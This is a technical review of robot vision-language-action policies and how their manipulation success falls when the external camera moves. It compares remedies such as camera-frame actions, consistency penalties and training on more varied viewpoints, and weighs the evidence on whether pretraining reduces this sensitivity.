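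| | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 16.0% |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0% | 68.0% | 55.3% | 29.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 35.7% | 14.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7% | 72.3% | 53.0% | 33.0% |
| Error in CamVLA's estimate of the camera's rotation | 2.5° | 4.7° | 6.0° | 9.4° |

Performance falls faster as the camera turns further. π0 lost 10 points over the first 5°, 14 over the next 5° and 23 over the last 5°, and GR00T's losses were nearly the same. At 1 m from the base, rotations of 5° to 15° move the camera by 9 to 26 cm. These ordinary VLAs had trained on five viewpoints, but that small amount of variety did not prevent the losses.

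CamVLA led π0 by 13 to 16 points at every offset, including 0°. From 0° to 15°, CamVLA dropped 49.7 points and π0 dropped 47.3, but CamVLA kept a larger share of its 0° rate (37 percent against 25), so which model is more robust depends on the measure. CamVLA's lead at 0° makes sense with five training cameras, because a base-frame policy has to infer which camera took the image and a camera-frame policy mostly doesn't.

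Errors in estimating R cause part of the remaining loss. When the camera was rotated 5°, the estimate was off by 4.7°, hardly better than assuming the camera had not moved. At 15°, it was off by 9.4°, enough to send a 10 cm reach about 1.6 cm off target.

Judging by the team's simulated experiments, though, an exact R would not have prevented most of the loss. The training cameras stood at regular intervals on an arc around the robot, and the test cameras stood between them. With training cameras 15° apart, the policy succeeded in 51.4 percent of attempts using its own estimate of R and 52.3 percent using the true one. At 45°, the test pictures were less familiar, and the rates fell to 21.2 and 26.3 percent.

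Li and colleagues also added random errors to the true rotation in simulation. An error of 5° lowered success only from 64.0 to 58.7 percent. However, the program drew a new error at every planning step, so the errors partly cancelled, whereas a real robot's estimate is probably off in the same direction throughout a reach. The simulated arm also received a new image every 5 steps, while the real arm moved for 20 steps, or two seconds, before a new image could correct it.

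CamVLA also ran while a person carried the camera around. Published pictures of these runs show that the method can work with a moving camera, but the team reported no success rates for them.

### Training the policy to give the same answer from two cameras

If unfamiliar images cause most of the drop in performance, changing the coordinates of the actions is not enough. Huang and colleagues keep the actions in the robot base frame and add a training penalty when the network predicts different movements from two images of the same moment. They tested this penalty on LIBERO-Plus.

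Their policy is π0.5, which generates actions by flow matching. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated chunk of actions a with random noise ε, in a proportion set by a number s between 0 and 1:

x = s·ε + (1 − s)·a

The network receives x, s and a picture, and should output the velocity u = ε − a, the direction that leads from the action to the noise. To produce an action later, the program starts from pure noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards. For the penalty, the network processes the same x twice, once with the picture from each camera, and outputs v₀ and v₁. The loss is

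½‖v₀ − u‖² + ½‖v₁ − u‖² + λ‖v₁ − v₀‖²

The first two terms are ordinary training on both views. The last one grows when the views lead to different outputs, and since x is the same, only the picture can cause that difference. Writing m for the average of the two outputs and d for half their difference turns the loss into

‖m − u‖² + (1 + 4λ)‖d‖²

Ordinary training on both views therefore already discourages disagreement, and the penalty increases the loss from it. With the team's λ of 0.1, that loss would be 1.4 times as large, but their code averages the terms over different numbers of action dimensions, which raises the factor to about 2.8.

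The two pictures have to show the same moment. When the team applied the penalty to pictures from different moments, simulated success with moved cameras fell from 87.2 to 25.8 percent. Laboratories therefore cannot apply it to demonstrations recorded separately from different cameras. The team had also tried feeding the policy image features that stay stable across views, without changing how it was trained to act. That version reached 15.3 percent, no better than the unmodified policy's 16.8.

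OC-VLA++ applies the same idea to camera-frame actions. The two outputs should then differ by a known rotation, so OC-VLA++ converts both to the robot base frame before comparing them. It needs only one real camera, because it uses a network that estimates depth from a single image to redraw each training picture from viewpoints up to 15 cm and 10° away. At the largest camera shift, successes rose from 49 to 58 of 120 for Dita and from 45 to 52 of 120 for the Qwen-based VLA. Either gain alone could be chance, but both policies improved at a pose outside the range of the redrawn pictures, and neither changed by more than a point at the training camera. The drops shrank to 20.0 and 15.9 points, a clearer reduction than camera-frame actions achieved alone.

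### Headphones, a battery and a laptop lid

Huang and colleagues' penalty raised successes on a real arm from 48 to 67 of 90 attempts at new camera positions, but the gain differed greatly among the three tasks. The team recorded 70 demonstrations of each task. One new position was farther away, one was between two of the training cameras, and one was higher with a more overhead view. Each entry is the number of successes in 30 attempts.

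| Task | Ordinary training, training cameras | Ordinary training, new cameras | With penalty, training cameras | With penalty, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a laptop lid | 30 | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Put a battery in a box | 25 | 17 | 26 | 23 |
| Take headphones off a stand | 25 | 5 | 24 | 14 |

The ordinary policy did equally well on the battery and headphone tasks from the training cameras. From the new cameras, it succeeded 8 fewer times with the battery and 20 fewer times with the headphones, so a task's difficulty from the original viewpoint did not predict how much performance would drop. Performance also dropped at the new position between two training cameras, where the policy took the headphones off the stand in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 8 and 9 of 10 from the neighbouring positions.

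The team traces the headphone failures to the last few centimetres before contact. The band is thin, some new views hide part of it, and a small error in approach angle makes the grasp fail. A laptop lid is large, and its hinge guides the motion once the gripper touches the lid, so an error of a centimetre or two matters much less.

Depth makes this worse, because an image shows movement along the line of sight poorly. If the earlier camera, with a focal length of 194 pixels, looks straight down from 1 m above the object, a gripper 2 cm too far to the side appears 3.9 pixels from its correct position. If the gripper is 2 cm too high, a part of it 5 cm wide spans 9.9 pixels instead of 9.7. The network would have to detect that difference of a fifth of a pixel or use another cue, such as a shadow. The same height error would be easy to see from the side. In the highest and most overhead new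 position, the ordinary policy failed all ten headphone attempts, and the policy with the penalty succeeded in four. The penalty teaches the network to respond consistently to what both cameras show, but it cannot add height information that the test image barely contains.

With the penalty, 14 of 30 headphone attempts succeeded from new cameras, compared with 5 under ordinary training. The team's 95 percent interval for the true success rate is 30 to 64 percent with the penalty and 7 to 34 percent under ordinary training. The difference on the battery task, 23 successes compared with 17, could easily be due to chance.

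Other studies only partly support the link between a task's precision and its sensitivity to viewpoint. In the CamVLA tests at 15°, neither ordinary VLA picked up and placed the banana in 60 attempts, while both still succeeded at some of the pushing and wiping. But GR00T's success rate at setting a basket upright also fell from 95 percent to zero. With the nearby camera in the 2025 OC-VLA study, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 6 to 1 of 10 at putting bread into a toaster but stayed at 5 of 10 at inserting a marker into a pen holder. It also did much worse at pushing a toy car, which requires no grasp. Ten attempts are too few to support a stronger conclusion, and success on a task may also drop because the new view hides the relevant part or because the task's demonstrations varied little.

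### Ten training views, or a wrist camera

*G3VLA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used two UR5 arms, one to do the task and one to hold the camera. This setup makes every viewpoint repeatable and lets the program calculate the camera's pose from the joint angles. The method adds the camera's intrinsics and extrinsics to the image tokens of an existing VLA and does not change the action coordinates. The researchers collected 120 demonstrations per task from ten viewpoints, then tested two of those and three new ones. Each policy had four attempts per viewpoint on each task, so 12 were from new viewpoints.

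The first task was moving a test tube between two holders. Adding the geometry did not change π0's score from new viewpoints but raised π0.5's from 5 to 7 of 12 at the end of training. The second task was stacking a container and pouring nuts, with half credit for stacking alone. Adding the geometry raised π0's score from new viewpoints from 75.0 to 87.5 percent and π0.5's from 66.7 to 79.2 percent, but it lowered π0.5's score at the training viewpoints from 100 to 87.5 percent. The size of these gains means little, because π0 without the geometry went from 5 to 7 successes on the test tube task between two saved versions of the same training run. Still, π0 without the geometry scored 100 percent on the nuts task from its training viewpoints and 75 percent from new ones, even though it was trained on ten viewpoints.

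The gains were more convincing in simulation, where Peng and colleagues could also test whether the geometry caused them. On LIBERO, π0 succeeded in 84.6 percent of trials without their method and 87.0 percent with it, but false camera parameters at test time lowered the latter to 79.2 percent. Camera pose errors of up to 1 cm and 1°, together with slightly wrong intrinsics, lowered success by 0.4 points.

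Among these studies, only Liu and colleagues report testing a Franka arm with a moved third-person camera and an unchanged wrist camera. Their model, OVOA-VLA, learns to predict movements in each camera's coordinates but controls the real arm with base-frame actions. They collected 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks with one fixed camera, then tested three of the tasks (stacking blocks, wiping a mark off a whiteboard and stacking three cups) with two other fixed cameras. With five attempts per task and camera, π0.5 succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts (95 percent Wilson interval 14 to 44 percent) and OVOA-VLA in 18 (42 to 75 percent).

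With its usual camera, π0.5 had succeeded in 72.5 percent of attempts across all six tasks. Although the wrist view helped OpenVLA-OFT a great deal in LIBERO-Plus, it therefore didn't prevent a large drop in π0.5's success rate. The real-arm evidence for this is 30 attempts at three tasks.

### Baselines, camera placements and the room

In each of these studies, the team that proposed the remedy also trained the baselines, and teams usually put more effort into their own method than into the alternative. None of the comparisons has been independently replicated. OC-VLA++ comes closest to a replication, but it shares two researchers with OC-VLA and follows its setup. The baselines also cannot be compared across laboratories because their training recipes differ too much. For example, π0 learned from 10 demonstrations per task in the OC-VLA study and from 500 in the CamVLA study.

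The evidence is also weaker than it would be from 90 independent attempts per policy. Huang and colleagues report p < 0.005 for 67 successes against 48, with 90 attempts each. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, but they come from three tasks and three camera positions, and the ordinary policy's success ranged from 20 of 30 at the farther position to 11 of 30 at the higher one. Three other positions could have given a much larger or smaller gap. Different training runs could also have changed the gap. In simulation the team trained each version three times, but the real-robot comparison uses one trained policy of each kind.

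Researchers also chose camera positions where the experiment would still work. CamVLA stopped at 15° because both policies did poorly beyond it, and its cameras only swung horizontally around the robot, which keeps the arm at the same distance and height in the picture. A knocked camera would more likely tilt or roll. In LIBERO-Plus, moving the camera straight back was the most damaging change for π0.5 without a wrist view. Among the physical tests, only Huang and colleagues single out a position that is mainly farther away, and it did the least damage of their three. Their policy had already trained on three cameras, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

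Four of the six studies gave the policies no wrist-camera image, so they probably overstate the performance loss for robots that have one. None reports moving the robot along its table or changing the table, so the background landmarks stayed where they were in training. CamVLA may depend especially on these landmarks because it estimates the camera's pose from features averaged over the whole image, much of which is table and floor.

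## Whether more pretraining reduces the sensitivity

π0 and GR00T N1.7 both came from extensive pretraining, and both still lost about 50 points when the camera swung 15° around a real robot. Benchmarks of other generalist policies agree, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). Such policies are usually more sensitive to the camera viewpoint, and to where the robot and objects start, than to lighting or background texture.

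More pretraining might reduce the sensitivity to camera viewpoint, since pretraining already helps with other visual changes. But laboratories then fine-tune the model on demonstrations from one fixed camera, which may undo any tolerance it had gained. The variety of camera positions in the data may also matter more than the amount of data.

Increasing the variety of pretraining data appears to reduce sensitivity to camera viewpoint more than increasing the amount. The evidence for this is strong for small policies in simulation but only suggestive for large models on real robots. There is a good argument that fine-tuning on data from one camera removes a pretrained model's tolerance to viewpoint shifts, but experiments so far have not measured this directly.

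### Five things that can grow

"More pretraining" or "more scale" can refer to at least five quantities. A fair test of any one of them varies it and holds the others fixed.

| What grows | What a controlled comparison holds fixed |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Training data, starting point, action format, training recipe |
| Image-text pretraining | Network and robot demonstrations |
| Number of robot demonstrations | Network, starting weights, range of camera positions |
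| Training steps | Network and data |
| Variety of camera positions | Network, number of demonstrations, rooms and tasks |

Each version must then be tested with both the original camera and a moved one, on tasks it completes often enough for a drop in success to be visible. Comparisons between published models rarely come close to this. In VLATest, OpenVLA kept a smaller share of its successes when the camera moved than the much smaller RT-1-400k did, but the two models differ in nearly every row of the table.

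### Larger networks, more images, more steps

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), the physical robot study of OpenVLA, MiniVLA and π0, also includes the closest test of network size. It compares OpenVLA with a version of MiniVLA that differs mainly in its language model, which has 0.5 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Both were trained on Bridge V2 and the same new demonstrations. Average success on changed instructions was 18 percent for the smaller model and 35 percent for the larger one, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.10). There is no sign that size helped with the camera change. OpenVLA failed all 20 attempts from the new camera pose, while the standard MiniVLA, which compresses several actions into each prediction, succeeded in 3.

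To test image-text pretraining, Gao and colleagues trained OpenVLA's architecture from random weights. Training error converged, but the robot failed completely at the basic tasks with the camera in its usual place. Pretraining was therefore necessary for a network of this size trained on this much robot data, but the run cannot show how pretraining affects performance when the camera moves.

They also added image-text data during robot training, with questions and answers about pictures making up a fifth of the mixture. Average success under visual changes rose from 30 to 45 percent (p = 0.048). But for the carrot and knife tasks, only two of the eight visual conditions involve a new camera pose. The others are distractors, a recoloured sink and a different plate, so the average could rise even if success from the new pose did not.

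In the main comparison, policies generally handled visual changes better than changes that required different movements, but viewpoint was an exception. Gao and colleagues suspect that image-text pretraining is more likely to make a policy robust to visual changes than to give it new behaviour. That would also explain why viewpoint was an exception. The caption "a carrot on a plate" is correct from any angle, so matching pictures with captions does little to teach a network to keep track of the camera, as a robot policy must.

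The *RayViT* experiments fit this explanation, since a pretrained encoder raised success there but barely shrank the drop after the cameras moved.

VLATest includes three copies of RT-1 that share an architecture and a dataset and differ only in the number of training steps. The copies with more training kept a larger share of their successes when the camera moved, though some of that gain may only reflect more consistent behaviour.

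### What DROID's 1,417 viewpoints have shown so far

Large robot datasets differ widely in how much their camera positions vary. According to *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), AgiBot World contains over 1 million demonstrations, all with one type of robot and one camera configuration. DROID is less than a tenth of that size, but its cameras moved from scene to scene.

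For *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), 50 people at 13 institutions collected 76,000 demonstrations over a year. They all used the same setup, a Franka arm on a wheeled desk with a wrist camera and two external cameras on adjustable tripods. In each new scene, they positioned the cameras for a good view and calibrated them. The collection software also occasionally prompted them to move and recalibrate the external cameras. The dataset covers 564 scenes and 1,417 external viewpoints.

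That is about 2.5 viewpoints per scene, barely more than the two cameras always present. A policy could therefore learn to associate a viewpoint with a particular room and its tasks, which is the kind of shortcut Xing and colleagues demonstrated with π0. It is also hard to tell from this count how spread out the positions are. *MolmoB0T* (2026), which presents policies trained entirely in simulation, describes DROID's external views as mostly from over the robot's left and right shoulders.

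Khazatsky and colleagues expected varied viewpoints to help policies handle new camera angles, but they did not test this separately. Their policies learned six tasks from 50 to 150 demonstrations each. One version trained only on the task's own demonstrations. The other two drew half of every training batch from another dataset, either DROID or a curated part of Open X-Embodiment, the larger public pool of robot data.

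Training with DROID gave the highest success rate, by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions and 17 in changed ones. The changes were mostly distractors and unfamiliar objects. Only the lentil-cooking task included a camera shift, and that test also added distractors. With only ten attempts per condition, it is unclear whether DROID made the policy more tolerant of a moved camera.

DROID's lead over Open X-Embodiment seems to come from its greater variety of scenes, since Open X-Embodiment has many more demonstrations but from fewer scenes. But DROID was also collected on the same robot hardware used in the tests, which may explain part of the lead.

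A second comparison holds dataset size and hardware constant. Khazatsky and colleagues drew one sample of 7,362 demonstrations from the 20 DROID scenes with the most data, and another of the same size at random from the whole dataset. The random sample gave better results in changed conditions. Because scenes differ in their rooms, objects and tables as well as their cameras, this result supports variety in general but doesn't show how much the cameras contributed.

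Gao and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of more robot data on viewpoint sensitivity by comparing OpenVLA pretrained only on Bridge V2 with the version pretrained on a much larger mixture from many robots. The larger mixture raised average success from 22 to 48 percent (p = 0.028) on changes that affect both the image and the required movement, such as a new object position. It did not significantly improve success from new viewpoints, where the Bridge-only model had some of its worst results.

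This is weak evidence that more pretraining data doesn't help, because each model had at most 20 attempts with the moved camera. Also, when the team trained the model further on the test scene, they kept the old mixture in the training data but left out DROID, the most varied source in the larger mixture.

### Ten demonstrations from five cameras, or twenty-five from one

Xie, Wang and colleagues separated the number of demonstrations from the variety of views more cleanly, in simulation, by studying demonstrations filmed by several cameras at once. Each extra camera films the same movements from another viewpoint, so the variety grows while the number of demonstrations stays fixed.

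The task was to pick up a can and put it in the right bin. One camera faced the robot from the front, and four others stood 15° to its left, right, above and below, on a sphere around the centre of the workspace. The diffusion policy took one external image at a time and encoded it with DINOv3, a network pretrained on a very large collection of images. The table shows success rates in percent for policies trained on images from the front camera alone or from all five.

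| Training cameras | Demonstrations | Tested from the front | From 15° left | From 15° above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 25 | 54 | 7 | 5 |
| Five | 10 | 37 | 30 | 37 |
| Five | 25 | 68 | 66 | 77 |

With one camera, going from 10 to 25 demonstrations tripled success from the front but added only 7 and 4 points from the other two views. Adding four cameras to the same 10 demonstrations added 30 and 36 points from those views. The extra demonstrations were more useful for someone who will never move the camera, since 25 from one camera beat 10 from five (54 against 37 percent), but the extra cameras were far more useful for someone who might.

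The pretrained encoder did not save the single-camera policy, which fell from 54 percent to 7 and 5.

The left and upper test cameras were among the five training cameras, so the results show that the policy can work from several familiar views, but not how it handles a new one. The five-camera results at the front view also match those that Xie and colleagues list for actions in the camera's coordinates, so the gain combines camera variety with a change of coordinates. The coordinates made little difference at the front view, however, where five-camera training with 25 demonstrations scored 68 percent with camera-frame actions and 65 percent with base-frame actions.

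More variety in training cameras is not always better for a given test camera. On a harder task, putting a square nut on a peg, Xie and colleagues trained on 50 demonstrations and tested from the front. Adding two cameras 15° to the sides raised success from 42 to 47 percent. Placing them at 30° gave 44 percent, and placing one at the side and one on top gave 40 percent. Training on views far from the working camera seems to help the policy little there. A laboratory that expects its tripod to get knocked would therefore gain more from extra cameras near the usual position than from cameras all around the room.

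### A million demonstrations with cameras all around the robot

*MolmoB0T*, from the research institute Ai2, generated 1.7 million demonstrations in simulation, about 1.5 million of them with a Franka arm set up as in DROID. A planning program solves each task in one of many simulated interiors. The external training camera takes a new random position in each episode, anywhere in a full circle around the workspace, 20 to 80 cm away and 5 to 60 cm above it. The program draws another position if the camera cannot see the gripper or the objects.

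The main policy, MolmoBot, builds on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. MolmoBot-Pi0 uses π0's architecture but learns only from the simulated robot data. Both policies also take a wrist image and the joint angles as input, and they output absolute joint targets. No policy in this group was trained on real robot data.

In simulation, the team tested picking up unfamiliar objects, first with a slightly perturbed camera over the robot's shoulder and then with cameras placed at random near the workspace. The table gives success rates in percent. π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5, had finished its training on DROID, and the team fine-tuned a second copy on their simulated data.

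| Policy | Shoulder camera | Random camera |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | 64.0 | 63.7 |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | 33.3 | 39.8 |
| π0.5, fine-tuned on the simulated data | 25.8 | 29.7 |
| π0.5-DROID | 7.0 | 8.0 |

The first three rows have margins of error of about 3 points, so random camera placement did not measurably reduce MolmoBot's performance. MolmoBot-Pi0 did slightly better with random placement, perhaps because some of the random cameras had a closer or clearer view. This is good evidence that a large image-based policy can work from almost any camera direction if its training covers that range. The training had covered viewpoints like those of the random test cameras, and the wrist camera, whose placement did not change, may also have helped.

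π0.5-DROID did not lose anything either, but a policy that succeeds in 7 percent of attempts has very little to lose. This test therefore says nothing about how much the camera matters to it.

*MolmoB0T* claims, based on real-robot tests, that policies trained on DROID are much more sensitive to the camera. The team ran 30 attempts in each of four rooms. Only the kitchen had its external camera at the robot's shoulder, as is common in DROID. The table shows the number of successes.

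| Policy | Kitchen | Workroom | Bedroom | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-DROID | 6 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| π0.5-DROID | 19 | 8 | 3 | 17 |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | 16 | 18 | 7 | 15 |
| MolmoBot | 21 | 27 | 26 | 21 |

π0.5-DROID did much better in the kitchen than in the other three rooms together (63 against 31 percent), while MolmoBot did slightly worse there. The team reads this as a difference in camera sensitivity, but the rooms also differ in objects, tasks, lighting and clutter. In the office, π0.5-DROID came within two successes of its kitchen result despite the less familiar camera. In the bedroom, where the objects lay on a bed, MolmoBot-Pi0 also did badly, although its training cameras had covered every direction. The camera probably explains some of π0.5-DROID's losses, but these trials cannot say how much.

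In smaller experiments on picking, the same team increased the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 while keeping the rooms and object types the same, and success improved steadily. Increasing the number of rooms at a fixed 50,000 demonstrations had little effect, which suggests that not all variety is equally useful. None of these experiments changed the number of camera positions, which Xie and colleagues found so important.

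The released data would allow that experiment. For the Franka episodes, the simulator also recorded a shoulder camera that moves by at most 5 cm and 8° from its usual position. Training the same network on the same demonstrations, but with that camera, would show how much of MolmoBot's tolerance comes from random camera placement. The team trained only on the wrist camera and one randomised external camera, and left the other recordings for future work.

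### Pretrained policies that kept an advantage after fine-tuning

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) at Toyota Research Institute compared policies with and without robot pretraining in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. They pretrained a large diffusion policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations from hundreds of tasks, then fine-tuned copies of it on single tasks. The control was a policy with the same architecture, trained from scratch on the same single task. Both used an image encoder pretrained with CLIP, so the comparison isolates the effect of the robot data.

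Each policy attempted each task 200 times in simulation under normal conditions and 200 times under changed ones. The changes included the pose and lens properties of the external cameras, but also the lighting and, in some scenes, the textures. On 16 tasks that also occurred in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better than the control on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 under changed ones. The control won on one task under each set of conditions.

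This is the best support for the view that more pretraining reduces viewpoint sensitivity, because the advantage of pretraining grew when conditions changed and fine-tuning did not eliminate it. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy was on average no better than the control in either condition. But the published comparison does not separate the effect of the cameras from that of the lighting and textures, so the larger advantage might come entirely from tolerance to lighting.

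Barreiros and colleagues also moved some real-robot tasks to stations that were absent from the fine-tuning data. This resembles a camera shift because the stations' external cameras are in noticeably different places, though the stations differ in other ways too. The fine-tuned policy again did better on average than the control, while the pretrained policy without fine-tuning did worse. The pretraining data came from the same group of stations, so it probably included the new stations' views, but with other tasks. If so, the result supports broad camera coverage more than it supports simply using more data.

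The team also varied the amount of pretraining data, using a quarter, half or all of their own tasks, and then adding public data. With a small amount of fine-tuning data, each increase improved the policies' progress on five new simulated tasks. They ran this experiment only under normal conditions, so it does not show whether more pretraining makes policies more tolerant of camera shifts or any other kind of change.

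The benefit of pretraining may be larger than the team's results suggest, because a data processing error gave some of the pretraining data the wrong scaling. A smaller rerun with the error corrected performed better under changed conditions and about the same under normal ones.

### What fine-tuning on one camera leaves free to change

The argument that fine-tuning can remove tolerance is simple. Let s be the state of the robot and scene, o(s, c) the picture that a camera in pose c takes of it, and a the demonstrated action. Fine-tuning on a single camera c₀ adjusts the weights θ to reduce

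L(θ) = average of ℓ(π(o(s, c₀); θ), a)

where π is the policy and ℓ measures its error. The policy's output for any other camera does not appear in this formula. Two sets of weights that agree on every picture from c₀ have the same loss, even if one works from everywhere and the other fails after a 5° turn. The only protection for earlier tolerance is that training starts from the pretrained weights and may not move far from them. Low learning rates, few steps and frozen layers all make large changes less likely.

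Another protection is to keep the pretraining data in the mixture:

L(θ) + λ × (the policy's error on the pretraining data)

The added term, weighted by λ, covers other cameras, but only in the rooms and tasks of the old data. The network can still learn to treat the new laboratory as a special case with one camera.

Gao and colleagues used this mixture, which they call co-fine-tuning, to preserve the models' original abilities. They also lowered the learning rate, because higher rates tended to worsen the training metrics on the old data, a direct sign of forgetting, though not one specific to viewpoints. In their test, policies trained on the mixture did not tolerate a new camera pose. The pretrained models may have had little tolerance to preserve, or their tolerance may not have carried over to the new scene. The team left a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning to future work.

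The strongest real-robot evidence against the idea that more pretraining reduces the sensitivity comes from Dita, the VLA that lost 17 to 30 points with base-frame actions after pretraining on DROID and fine-tuning on one fixed camera. But the published results don't include a version without DROID or a test of the pretrained model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning removed some tolerance to viewpoint shifts or pretraining never provided much.

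π0.5 points the same way from the other side. Fine-tuned on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and without its wrist image, it lost half its successes when the camera turned by 2° to 10°. Fine-tuned on the MolmoBot data, with cameras all around the robot, it showed no loss from random placement. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, and the second policy also had a wrist camera. Still, the pattern fits the idea that the cameras in the last stage of training matter most.

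Settling the question would require four policies with the same architecture. Two would start from a model pretrained on many viewpoints and two from a model without that pretraining. In each pair, one policy would learn the task from a fixed camera and the other from several cameras, with the same number of demonstrations. If pretraining brings lasting tolerance, then among the two policies trained on one camera, the pretrained one should lose less performance when the viewpoint shifts. Testing the pretrained model before fine-tuning, on tasks it can already do, would show how much tolerance it had initially.

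Such an experiment needs many attempts, which may be why the studies so far have not run it. Comparing the drops of two policies involves four success rates. If each is near one half and is measured over n independent attempts, the standard error of the difference between the drops is about 1/√n. Detecting a 15-point difference with 80 percent probability takes about 350 attempts per rate, or 1,400 for one pair of policies and 2,800 for all four. Li, Jiang and colleagues ran 300 attempts per camera offset for each policy in the CamVLA study, so an experiment of this size is possible on real robots, and it would be much easier in simulation.
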